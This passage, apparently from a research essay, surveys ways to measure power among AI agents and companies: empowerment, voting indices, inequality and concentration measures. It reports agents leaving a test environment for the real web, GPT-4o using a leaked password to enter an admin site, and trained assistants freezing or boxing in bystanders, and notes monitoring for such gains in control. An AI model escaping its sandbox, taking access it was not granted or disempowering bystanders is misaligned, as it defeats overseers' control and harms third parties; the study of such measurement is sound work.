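The result depends on how the person makes the choice. An agent could pick one of 1,024 settings from a single long list, or it could set ten switches one after another. If β is 3 for each decision, the chance of getting the desired setting is 2% from the list and 62% switch by switch. Applied to the four agents with ζ = 2, the formulas give these scores:

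| Outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Heitzig and Potham, one list (bits) | Heitzig and Potham, switch by switch (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.94 | 2.39 | 3.44 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.999 | −1.40 | 8.60 |

The complaints agent, which has four outcomes, chooses among its departments in a single step, so its two scores are the same. The agent with ten switches ranks last if it uses a list and first if it uses switches, although its outcomes are the same in both cases. A better interface can therefore increase an actor's power without adding options, and measuring the power of an agent that makes mistakes requires a model of how it decides as well as a record of what it could do.

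### Estimates for language-model agents

Calculating any of these measures exactly requires knowing the probability of every result of every action, which nobody knows for an AI agent on the open web. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates empowerment from records of what agents did. Its measure, effective empowerment, is the information that an agent's action gives about a later state when the agent behaves as it normally does. Unlike the original measure, it involves no search for the most informative mix of actions, so an agent that could reach 1,024 outcomes but always chose the same one would score zero.

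A method called EELMA first turns each text observation and action into a list of numbers. A neural network then learns to recognise which later observation follows from the current one, both with and without the agent's action as input. The more the action improves this recognition, the higher the estimate of what the agent can bring about. The method doesn't require information about the agent's goal or whether the agent achieved it.

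Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on a small grid and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between rods. Both are simple enough that the true values can be calculated, and EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with them. On the grid, an agent shut in by immovable boxes scored lower than one with an open route, and an agent that could push the boxes scored highest. When the researchers stopped telling agents to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

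Text observations make estimation harder because one state can have many descriptions. With reworded observations on the grid, a direct count was off by 0.30 bits on a typical state and EELMA by only 0.05. But in the Tower of Hanoi, rewording cut EELMA's average estimate from 0.22 to 0.03 bits, when the true figure was about 0.30.

Song and colleagues then applied the method to WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on imitation websites. The four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, date from 2024 and 2025 and are far behind those of late 2026, so the results are more informative about the method than about current agents. On three of the four kinds of website, models with higher effective empowerment did better at the tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, and Song and colleagues suspect that reasoning about prices was the bottleneck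 there. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, had weaker correlations.

Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was an exception. It did badly on the imitation Reddit but had fairly high effective empowerment. In 43 of its 106 runs, it had left the test environment for outside websites, often the real Reddit. Song and colleagues regard this as an artificial boost to the score. They are right if the score is meant to measure capability, but an agent that can leave its test environment does have more options than one that can't, which matters when measuring power.

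High scores can also come from errors alone. In a simulated airline's customer service, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. But in a simulated shop, where the models completed only 3–7% of tasks, the smallest models scored highest. They invented many different invalid commands and received many different error messages, so their actions predicted what came next.

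Song and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect an agent gaining access. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and left the username and password on another page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini never did. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.15 bits when an agent typed a valid password and −0.11 bits when it typed an invalid one. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative figure reflects estimation error. The difference was statistically significant, and the method needed no prior information that passwords matter. A monitor might use such jumps to flag moments when an agent gains control, but it would miss an agent that had access and was not yet using it.

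### What each measure needs to know

| Measure | What the measurer has to supply | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | A world model, a horizon and a list of distinct states | It ignores what outcomes are worth and can overrate unreliable options |
| POWER | A world model, a discount rate and a distribution of goals | It assumes perfect choice, and its rankings depend on the goals |
| Heitzig and Potham | A world model, a discount rate, a list of goals, ζ and a model of how the actor chooses | Splitting one goal into several raises the score |
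| Effective empowerment | Many records of the agent's behaviour | It misses unused abilities and can count varied errors as control |

A discount rate works like a horizon, except that it reduces the weight of later outcomes gradually instead of cutting them off. In Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes ten steps away is worth 0.71 bits if the discount rate is 0.99 and −2.04 bits if it is 0.9. The score of a slow but thorough agent therefore depends heavily on the discount rate, which may have no obvious value.

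The list of goals raises the same difficulty as the list of options did. Counting each refund amount as a separate goal raises the refund agent's measured power from 1 bit to 5.7. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals have many more variations than others, and suggest making every state of the world a possible goal instead. That removes the need for a separate list, but the result still depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

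Errors in the world model can be harder to notice. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent that loses its payment card but can get it back on the next step has lost at most 0.01. If the model wrongly assumes that the agent can get the card back, a serious loss of power will look trivial.

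A model can also leave out something the agent will find. Anyone who assessed the shop's administration site without knowing about the page of passwords would have concluded that every agent was locked out. Even a measurer who knew about the page would have needed to know that GPT-4o could use it and GPT-4o-mini could not. All three original measures also describe one actor at a time, so the actor's effects on other people's options affect the score only if the measurer includes them in the states or goals.

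## Influence that depends on what others do

Two AI travel agents are trying to book the last seat on a flight for different customers. Either can book it if the other doesn't, so measuring each agent separately would put "seat booked" in both option sets. If each agent can either book the seat or not, that suggests four combinations, but only three are possible because they can't both book it. Separate counts therefore overstate what the pair can do, and they don't show that each agent can keep the other from booking the seat.

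One solution is to hold everyone else's choices fixed and define an agent's menu as the set of outcomes it can cause by varying its own choice. If the second agent ignores the flight, the first agent's menu contains "seat" and "no seat". Once the second agent has booked, the first agent's menu contains only "no seat". Because the menu depends on what the others do, measuring an agent's influence requires either finding out what they actually do or averaging over what they might do.

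### Voting power

Voting is the best-studied case. Suppose companies A, B and C share a data centre and have 50, 49 and 1 votes on how to run it. A proposal needs 51 votes to pass. A can't pass anything alone, but nothing passes without A, because B and C have only 50 votes between them. A needs the support of either B or C, so B and C are equally powerful, although B has 49 times as many votes.

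A voter is decisive when its menu contains both results, pass and fail, so that its own vote determines the result. A is decisive unless B and C both vote no, so it is decisive in three of the four ways they can vote. B is decisive only if A votes yes and C votes no, and C only if A votes yes and B votes no, so each is decisive in one of four cases. The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, divides each voter's chance of being decisive by the total of these chances, so 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 become shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

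Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different index in 1954. If the companies come out in favour of a proposal one after another, a company's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of possible orders in which its votes bring the total to 51. Of the six possible orders, A completes the majority in the four where it comes second or third. When A comes first, the next company completes it. The index is therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

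Both indices can be read as a voter's chance of being decisive, but under different assumptions about the other voters. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), a study of Germany's Pirate Party, cites a proof by Philip Straffin that the Banzhaf index treats voters as independent and the Shapley-Shubik index treats them as alike. Under the Banzhaf index, each of the other voters is equally likely to vote yes or no. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, they share a single probability p of voting yes, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. A is then decisive with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which averages 2/3, and B with probability p(1 − p), which averages 1/6.

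AI voters could be more alike than either index allows for. If B and C handed their votes to copies of one model that always agreed, they would form a bloc with 50 votes, and A would be decisive half the time instead of three-quarters. If A and C did this instead, their 51 votes would leave B with no power. Companies that own stakes in one another raise a similar problem.

The four agents from the earlier sections also show how an agent's share of the votes can differ from its share of the power. Suppose they vote on a shared decision, with weights equal to their empowerment in bits: 1, 2, 4 and 10. If 9 of the 17 votes are enough, the largest agent decides everything with 59% of the votes. If the threshold rises to 12, it needs the support of the agent with 4 votes or the one with 2. The agents with 10, 4 and 2 votes then have Banzhaf shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and the agent with one vote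 still has none.

From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Council of Ministers of what became the European Union, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass. As Felsenthal and Machover (2003) point out in *A Priori Voting Power*, Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so their votes in favour either reached 12 without Luxembourg or came to at most 10.

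Even so, Luxembourg would have been on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible splits, purely by luck, so an actor can often get its way and still have no influence. To remove the luck, Lionel Penrose had proposed doubling a voter's success rate and subtracting 1. Luxembourg scores 2 × 32/64 − 1 = 0. France would have won in 42 of the splits, so it scores 2 × 42/64 − 1 = 5/16, which is exactly its chance of being decisive.

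Dividing each voter's Penrose measure by the total for all voters gives the Banzhaf index, but it loses information. Each of three voters is decisive half the time under simple majority but only a quarter of the time under unanimity. Each voter's share is one-third under both rules, so the shares don't show that requiring unanimity halves every voter's influence. Reporting only shares of power over AI could hide a general loss of control in the same way.

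### What the indices assume about winning

Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two kinds of voting power. When a vote decides whether a policy goes ahead, power is influence over the result, which Penrose's measure captures. When the winners divide a fixed prize, such as seats in a government, power is the share a voter can expect. Shapley and Shubik had this second kind in mind. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that anyone can measure it consistently, because there is no satisfactory general theory of how three or more parties bargain.

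Different assumptions about bargaining also lead to different indices. The Felsenthal index assumes that only the smallest winning coalitions form, since each member then gets the largest share. In the data-centre example, these are A with B and A with C. If the two are equally likely and the partners split the prize evenly, A expects 1/2, and B and C expect 1/4 each. Across the three indices, A's share of power ranges from 1/2 to 2/3, while B and C always have equal shares. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) extends the Felsenthal index to voters who belong to standing groups and applies it to the International Monetary Fund, but notes that no index suits every purpose.

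### The objection from preferences

Critics complain that the indices leave out what voters want. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, add that the indices can't account for procedure, especially who sets the agenda. In an earlier article, they argued that the indices overstate the power of governments with extreme preferences and understate the power of those nearer the centre.

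Suppose three governments with one vote each must set a budget by majority, and they want 10, 50 and 90 billion. Both indices give each government a third of the power. But a majority prefers 50 to any lower figure, and a different majority prefers it to any higher one, so the government that wants 50 will probably get its way.

Felsenthal and Machover argue that the indices measure the power a voting rule itself grants, and concede that they don't measure the power of known voters on known issues. The designers of a constitution need to know what power the rule grants before anyone can tell what each voter will want. Equal voting power in this sense resembles equality before the law, which doesn't promise equal success. They also regard the indices as the best long-run estimate when future issues are unpredictable. Felsenthal and Machover (2000) had already called for a unified approach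 to the power that comes from the rules and the power that voters actually have, in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*.

Their reply works well for drafting the voting rules of a new body to oversee AI, but it is less useful for working out who controls an existing board whose members' views are known.

Researchers also disagree about whether a measure of power may use preferences at all. Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argued that power is an ability, so it can't depend on what the players want. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, defended measures that take preferences into account. Basteck and Lojkine offer a way to satisfy both sides by keeping the other players' preferences as they are and varying only those of the player whose power is being measured.

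If the rule is to adopt the middle of the three figures, and the other two governments name 10 and 90, the central government can bring about any budget from 10 to 90. The government that wants 10 can bring about only budgets from 50 to 90, and the one that wants 90 only budgets from 10 to 50. The central government has twice the range of either of the others, which can move the budget from 50 only in the direction they don't want.

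### Freedom, power over others and welfare

Basteck and Lojkine use menus to treat option counts and voting indices as versions of the same thing. An ordinary option set is the menu of someone who chooses alone. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter's menu has two members if the voter is decisive and one if not, so its average size is 1 plus the chance of being decisive. In the data-centre example, the average size under Banzhaf's assumption is 1.75 for A and 1.25 each for B and C.

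An agent's freedom is its menu of outcomes that matter to the agent itself, and its power over others is its menu of outcomes that matter to them. Suppose three employees pick offices in a fixed order, and the second and third rank the offices in the same way. The first can have any of the three offices, and each choice leaves the other two with a different pair, so the first employee's freedom and power over the others are both 3. The two measures can differ. For the bank that doesn't care which of two applicants its agent turns down, freedom is 1 and power over the applicants is 2. Economists call an agent "bossy" if it can change what others get without changing what it gets itself.

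The framework also connects menus to welfare for strategy-proof rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. Each agent gets the best outcome on its menu under such a rule, so it can't do worse if a new strategy-proof rule keeps everything on the old menu. Basteck and Lojkine prove that, if any outcome could be an agent's favourite, the new rule is at least as good for everyone, whatever they want, only if it removes nothing from anybody's menu. Otherwise, an agent who most wanted a removed outcome would be worse off.

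The theorem requires the new menu to contain the old one. Replacing one excellent option with five poor ones makes a menu longer but can leave its holder worse off.

When actors compete for scarce things, one actor's menu of options often grows at another's expense. Suppose n employees with independent, random tastes must divide n offices, one each. Basteck and Lojkine prove that every allocation rule gives employees the same average freedom, (n + 1)/2 offices, if it leaves no mutually beneficial swaps and no group can gain by misreporting its tastes. For example, three employees who choose in a fixed order have menus of 3, 2 and 1 offices, an average of 2. Such rules differ only in how they distribute freedom, so an average can't distinguish between them.

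These rules also differ in how much control one person can have over another. If employees choose in a fixed order, the last one never has a choice, but nobody can move a particular colleague between more than two offices. If each employee instead starts with one office and can trade, everyone can choose any office under some combination of the others' wishes, but under other combinations, one employee's choice can put a colleague in any office. With four or more employees, no rule of this kind can both prevent anyone from moving a particular colleague between more than two offices and let every employee choose any office under some combination of the others' wishes.

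In the trading version, employees whose starting offices have higher prices have larger menus. Basteck and Lojkine suggest that property can therefore give its owners power even in a competitive market.

Most economic life, however, isn't strategy-proof. Buyers bluff, and sellers raise prices to see who will pay. When an AI company changes its prices, its customers and rivals adapt, so a menu calculated with their behaviour held fixed leaves out much of the effect. Basteck and Lojkine hope to extend the framework to cases where other players respond, which would let it cover monopoly power.

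### When helping one person disempowers another

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures an AI assistant's effect on someone it isn't trying to help. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. The assistant can have this effect without aiming to harm the others or having any information about them.

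Yang and colleagues use effective empowerment, the information that a person's ordinary actions give about what happens later. They add up a bystander's effective empowerment over a whole run, giving later steps slightly less weight, and define:

bystander disempowerment = bystander's total with a reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

A positive result means the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The paper also proves that this happens if the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough that the bystander loses more than it gains elsewhere.

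The experiments used a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each took the shortest path to a goal, and whenever one of them reached it, a new goal appeared elsewhere. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant either with a reward for raising the user's empowerment or with a reward for helping the user reach a goal that the assistant inferred. Neither reward depended on what happened to the bystander. For comparison, another assistant acted at random.

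Each row of the table covers 100 randomly generated layouts and gives the share in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

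The two kinds of training used the same layouts, so the gap between 27% and 96% must come from what the assistants learned to do. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-serving assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowerment-trained assistant had less reason to do so, because it estimated the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander would move at random. Greater ability sometimes lowered the rate. Among assistants trained on empowerment, it fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box, perhaps because they had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

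In one of the layouts with the most disempowerment, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up staying on the bystander's goal. In another, the assistant arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. In a third, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it in place because the user never needed to go there.

Whether the trapped bystander counts as disempowered depends on the reference. A random assistant will sometimes move the box by accident, so an assistant that leaves it alone counts as disempowering the bystander, even though the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant. Any fall in empowerment also counts, however small, so rates near 50% are little guide to how much bystanders lost on average. The layouts were artificial, since each began with boxes next to the user. The results show that an assistant can learn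 to help one person while disempowering another, but not how often this would happen in an office.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this joint objective on 110 other layouts, where the user and bystander had to collect a key before entering their goals. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer.

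The trial gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer about whom to favour. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them could do. So measuring the assistant's effect on other people doesn't settle how much help its user should give up for their sake.

### Giving up options and holding them by permission

More options can weaken an actor in a negotiation. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $19,000 would now leave him $4,000 worse off, so he would walk away instead. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale, he has to accept it, and the buyer gets the lower price because he gave up the option to pay more.

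An agent with fixed instructions can have the same advantage. In another version, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months. An AI purchasing agent would have this advantage if its operator couldn't raise its spending limit before the deadline and the seller could verify that.

The tactic can fail if the seller doesn't know about the commitment or pays the third party to cancel the bet. If buyer and seller commit themselves at the same time to incompatible prices, there is no sale. When the tactic works, the buyer's bargaining position improves, but a count of options shows a loss of power. A menu doesn't show the gain either, because it holds the seller's choice fixed and the gain comes from the seller's response.

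Counting an actor's options can also mislead when another actor is free to take them away. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with their choices at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a benevolent master, for example, still has to stay in the master's favour.

Suppose two small companies offer the same service, one using a model on its own machines and the other renting access that the supplier can cancel at any time. They have the same options today, so counting their options would give them equal scores. A measurer could reduce the second company's score by the chance of cancellation. That would not fully answer Pettit, because the company may avoid criticising its supplier or competing with it even if cancellation is very unlikely. The measurer also needs to record who can withdraw each option.

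This can reverse the ranking of the four agents. Suppose the smallest agent, instead of handling refunds, can either leave the largest agent running or switch it off. The counts are still 2 and 1,024, but the largest agent now has its 1,024 outcomes only while the smallest one leaves it running.

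## Indices of inequality and of concentration

Once every actor has a score, the last step is to choose an index. The standard indices assume that amounts can be added and compared as ratios. This is true of computer chips but may not be true of counts of options, so the examples here use chips.

Suppose companies A, B, C and D hold 75,000, 125,000, 200,000 and 600,000 AI chips, a million in total. The average holding is 250,000.

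### Three indices of inequality

The Lorenz curve, which the economist Max Lorenz introduced in 1905, shows the whole distribution. It plots the share of the total that the smallest 25% of actors hold, then the smallest 50%, and so on. Here the smallest company has 7.5% of the chips, the smallest two have 20% and the smallest three have 40%. If all four had the same number, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The further the curve falls below that diagonal, the more unequal the distribution.

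The Gini coefficient measures how far it sags. It is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It also equals half the average gap between two actors picked at random, divided by the average holding. If xᵢ is what actor i holds, n is the number of actors and μ is the average holding:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²μ)

The gaps within the six pairs of companies add up to 1,650,000 chips. The formula counts each pair twice, so G = 3,300,000 / (2 × 16 × 250,000) = 0.41. The coefficient is 0 when everyone holds the same amount. Its highest value, when one actor holds everything, is (n − 1)/n, or 0.75 for four companies.

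The Theil index comes from information theory. It compares each holding with the average:

T = (1/n) × sum of (xᵢ/μ) × ln(xᵢ/μ)

The four companies hold 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 2.4 times the average number of chips, which gives a Theil index of T = 0.30. The highest possible value for four companies is ln 4, or 1.39. The number is hard to picture, but it can be split exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. If A and B are Chinese and C and D are American, the gap between the two countries accounts for 0.19 of the 0.30, or 63%. The gaps between companies in the same country account for the other 0.11, with each country weighted by its share of the chips. Cowell describes a family of indices that split by group, called generalised entropy, which doesn't include the Gini coefficient.

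Anthony Atkinson's index, published in 1970, begins with an imaginary judge who dislikes inequality. The judge names an equal equivalent, the amount that would be just as good as the actual distribution if every actor held it. The index is the fraction by which this amount falls short of the average:

A = 1 − e/μ, where e = (the average of xᵢ^(1 − ε))^(1/(1 − ε))

The value of ε (epsilon) sets how strongly the judge dislikes inequality. D has eight times as many chips as A, so the judge gives an extra chip for A eight times the weight of an extra chip for D when ε = 1, and 64 times the weight when ε = 2. When ε = 1, the equal equivalent e is the geometric mean, which is 183,000 chips in the example, and the index is 0.27. The judge therefore thinks the actual distribution is no better than an equal one with 27% fewer chips.

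*Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) says the great strength of this approach is that its value judgements are explicit. Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently reached similar ideas in 1969, according to a tribute to Atkinson by Aaberge and others (2017).

### Four axioms and what they settle

The Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices all obey four axioms:

1. Anonymity. If two companies swap holdings, inequality stays the same.
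2. Scale invariance. Multiplying every holding by the same number leaves inequality unchanged.
3. Replication invariance. Adding an exact copy of every actor, with the same holdings, leaves inequality unchanged.
4. The transfer principle. Moving chips from a smaller holder to a larger one increases inequality, and moving them the other way lowers it if the two companies don't change places.

Some plausible measures of inequality can stay the same when one company takes another's chips. One is the average distance from the mean. If B takes 25,000 of A's chips and both companies remain below the mean, A moves away from the mean by as much as B moves towards it, so the average doesn't change.

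Scale invariance is the easiest axiom to dispute for measuring power. If two companies grow from 100 and 200 chips to 100,000 and 200,000, the ratio between them stays the same, but the gap becomes a thousand times larger. Cowell mentions an alternative axiom, under which inequality stays the same when every actor gains the same amount. By that standard, inequality between the two companies has risen. Someone who thinks a company's power depends on how many more chips it has than its rivals, not the ratio, might prefer this axiom.

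The axioms also imply that inequality is greater when one of four companies holds everything than when one of two does. *Economic Inequality*, a textbook chapter, derives this in three steps. If one company has 100 chips and another has 0, then by replication four companies with 100, 100, 0 and 0 are just as unequal. Moving all the chips of one of the two holders to the other gives 200, 0, 0 and 0, which is more unequal. Halving every holding then gives 100, 0, 0 and 0 and leaves inequality unchanged. Some economists reject the conclusion because one company has everything in both cases.

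The Lorenz curve contains no information about who holds what, how many actors there are or how large the total is, so it satisfies the first three axioms. It also satisfies the transfer principle, because moving chips from a smaller holder to a larger one lowers the curve between the two and leaves the rest unchanged. Conversely, when one curve lies below another, transfers of this kind can always turn the higher curve into the lower one, once the two distributions have the same number of actors and the same total. *Economic Inequality* concludes that an index obeys the four axioms if and only if it agrees with the Lorenz curves whenever one lies below the other.

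Cowell's figures for US household incomes illustrate the result. The Lorenz curve for 2004 lies below the curve for 1974 throughout, so every index that satisfies the axioms must have risen, but the size of the rise depends on the index. The Gini coefficient went up by 18%, from 0.395 to 0.466, while the Theil index went up by 52%, from 0.267 to 0.406.

### When Lorenz curves cross

The axioms don't determine which of two distributions is more unequal if their curves cross. Suppose the four companies hold 25,000, 175,000, 400,000 and 400,000 chips instead. The smallest company's share falls from 7.5% to 2.5%, but the smallest three's combined share rises from 40% to 60%, so the curves cross. *Economic Inequality* compares the same two sets of numbers as incomes. Two transfers would produce this change: 50,000 chips from A to B, which increases inequality, and 200,000 from D to C, which reduces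 it. The axioms don't determine which transfer matters more.

| Index | One giant | Two giants | More unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.413 | 0.338 | One giant |
| Theil | 0.304 | 0.256 | One giant |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.070 | One giant |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.152 | Two giants |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.267 | 0.349 | Two giants |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0.429 | 0.685 | Two giants |

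A judge with a low ε is mainly concerned about the company with 600,000 chips, and one with a high ε about the company with 25,000. *Simple Formulae for Optimal Income Taxation and the Measurement of Inequality* notes that whenever two Lorenz curves cross, some judges who dislike inequality will prefer one distribution and some the other. Anyone who uses the Gini coefficient also favors one of these judgments over the other, but the formula has no parameter that shows which one.

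An index of income inequality can reasonably give more weight to people who have less, since an extra dollar usually helps a poor person more than a rich one. A company with few chips has no similar claim to more. For power, ε is meaningful only if it expresses a judgement about the people the companies affect, such as whether customers are worse served when the smallest supplier shrinks or when the largest one grows.

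### Indices of concentration

*The Measurement of Concentration* (Hannah and Kay, 1977) defines the process of concentration as a rise in how much economic activity large firms control. The corresponding curve plots the combined share of actors, added from largest to smallest, against the number of actors rather than the percentage of actors.

The simplest index, the top-k share, is a single point on this curve. With one giant, the largest company has 60% of the chips, the largest two have 80% and the largest three have 92.5%. With two giants, the figures are 40%, 80% and 97.5%. So the one-giant market is more concentrated if k = 1, the two markets tie if k = 2, and the two-giant market is more concentrated if k = 3. Transfers among the top k companies also leave the index unchanged. If D took 50,000 chips from C, the top-two share would still be 80%.

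The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, uses every actor's share. With sᵢ for actor i's share as a fraction:

HHI = 10,000 × sum of sᵢ²

Squaring gives large shares extra weight. The index is 4,213 with one giant and 3,513 with two. Divided by 10,000, it is the chance that two chips picked at random belong to the same company, which is 42% with one giant and 35% with two. Ecologists apply the same formula to species and call it Simpson's index, as *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* recounts. According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, Albert Hirschman introduced the index to economics in 1945, before Orris Herfindahl. Competition authorities use it to screen mergers. A merger immediately raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' percentage shares, so if A and B merged, it would rise by 2 × 7.5 × 12.5, or about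 188 points.

An HHI of 4,213 is easier to interpret as the number of equal actors that would give the same figure. This effective number is 1 divided by the sum of squared shares, with shares expressed as fractions. The one-giant market is as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal companies, and the two-giant market as one with 2.8.

Squaring is only one way to weight the shares. Hannah and Kay's family of indices raises each share to a power q, which the measurer chooses:

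effective number = (sum of sᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

If q = 0, the effective number is the number of actors. As q approaches 1, it approaches e raised to the entropy of the shares, where entropy is minus the sum of sᵢ × ln(sᵢ). If q = 2, it is the effective number that corresponds to the HHI. As q grows without limit, it approaches 1 divided by the largest share. For the one-giant market, these values are 4, 2.95, 2.37 and 1.67, in that order.

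The choice of q can change the direction of a trend. In *The Anatomy of Concentration*, Ahern, Kong and Yan (2024) calculated effective numbers of employers in the average US industry, excluding firms with fewer than 20 workers.

| Power | Effective firms, 1990 | Effective firms, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 941 | 1,106 |
| q = 1 | 650 | 693 |
| q = 2 | 47 | 28 |

Employment became much more concentrated over those thirty years when measured by the HHI, but slightly less concentrated when measured with q = 1. The two measures differ because both the number of firms and the dominance of the largest had grown, and the HHI gives more weight to dominance.

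Ahern and colleagues prefer q = 1 because it gives the number of firms and the evenness of their shares equal influence. They also show that if firm sizes follow the very uneven distributions that economists usually find, the theoretical value of the HHI may not exist, and estimates from small samples can be badly biased. These are good reasons to be careful with the HHI when estimating a trend across thousands of firms, but they matter less in a market with five AI developers whose shares are known. Someone who is worried about very large firms may also want an index that gives those firms the most weight, as the HHI does.

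Hannah and Kay also proposed tests for a good concentration index, which Latreille and Mackley set out for students in *Using Excel to Illustrate Hannah and Kay's Concentration Axioms*. If one market's concentration curve lies above another's throughout, the index should rank the first market as more concentrated. The index should rise when sales move from a smaller firm to a larger one, or when any firms merge. It should fall when a new firm enters that is smaller than the average incumbent.

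The size limit on entrants is needed because a large entrant can raise the HHI even as the number of firms grows. If a newcomer took 80% of a market from two equal firms, leaving each with 10%, the HHI would rise from 5,000 to 6,600.

### Why the two kinds of index part

The HHI can be split into a part that depends on inequality and a part that depends on the number of actors. An actor's share is its holding divided by the total, and the total is n × μ. So:

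sum of sᵢ² = (sum of xᵢ²) / (n²μ²) = (average of xᵢ²) / (nμ²)

The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, μ² + σ², where σ is the standard deviation. Dividing by μ² leaves 1 + σ²/μ². The ratio σ/μ is the coefficient of variation, or CV, which is itself an inequality index that obeys the four axioms. Therefore:

HHI = 10,000 × (1 + CV²)/n

For the one-giant market, CV² is 0.685, and 10,000 × 1.685/4 gives 4,213 again.

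The CV and the Gini coefficient are both 0 whether a market has two equal firms or a hundred, but the HHI is 5,000 with two firms and 100 with a hundred. If one firm holds the whole market, the HHI is 10,000 regardless of how many other firms have nothing, while the Gini coefficient rises with the number of firms, from 0.5 with two to 0.75 with four.

The replication axiom distinguishes indices of inequality from indices of concentration. Adding a copy of every actor leaves inequality unchanged but doubles the effective number of actors, because the same total is now spread over twice as many. Ahern and colleagues make this doubling a separate axiom.

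Bajo-Rubio and Salas (2002), in *Inequality foundations of concentration measures*, show that every index in Hannah and Kay's family splits into the number of firms and a generalised entropy index of inequality. With q = 1, the inequality part is the Theil index, T, and the effective number of firms is n × e^(−T). In the one-giant market, this number is 4 × e^(−0.304), or 2.95.

The Gini coefficient and the HHI can rank two markets differently even when both have the same number of actors. Suppose three companies hold 3, 12 and 12 chips in one market and 4, 9 and 14 in another. The first market has a lower Gini coefficient (0.22 against 0.25) but a higher HHI (4,074 against 4,019). When the number of actors is equal, the HHI ranks markets in the same order as the CV, so it can disagree with the Gini coefficient only if the Lorenz curves cross.

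### A growing fringe

Suppose two companies each hold 50 of the 100 chips in a market. Ten small companies then enter and acquire one chip each, leaving the original two with 45 each. Later, the ten small companies merge.

| Measure | Two with 50 | Two with 45, ten with 1 | After the ten merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Top-two share | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| HHI | 5,000 | 4,060 | 4,150 |
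| Effective number, q = 2 | 2 | 2.46 | 2.41 |
| Effective number, q = 1 | 2 | 3.25 | 2.58 |
| Number of companies | 2 | 12 | 3 |

When the small companies enter, inequality rises sharply but concentration falls. The HHI equals (1 + CV²)/n, where 1 + CV² is the factor for inequality. That factor rises from 1 to 4.87, but n rises proportionally more, from 2 to 12, so the HHI falls. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) find the same combination in a growing network of AI companies, where the Gini coefficient and the effective number have both tended to rise.

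The two indices give different results because the Gini coefficient measures only unevenness among the companies in the market. Before the small companies entered, it compared the two large companies only with each other. Afterwards, it also compared them with ten companies that had almost nothing.

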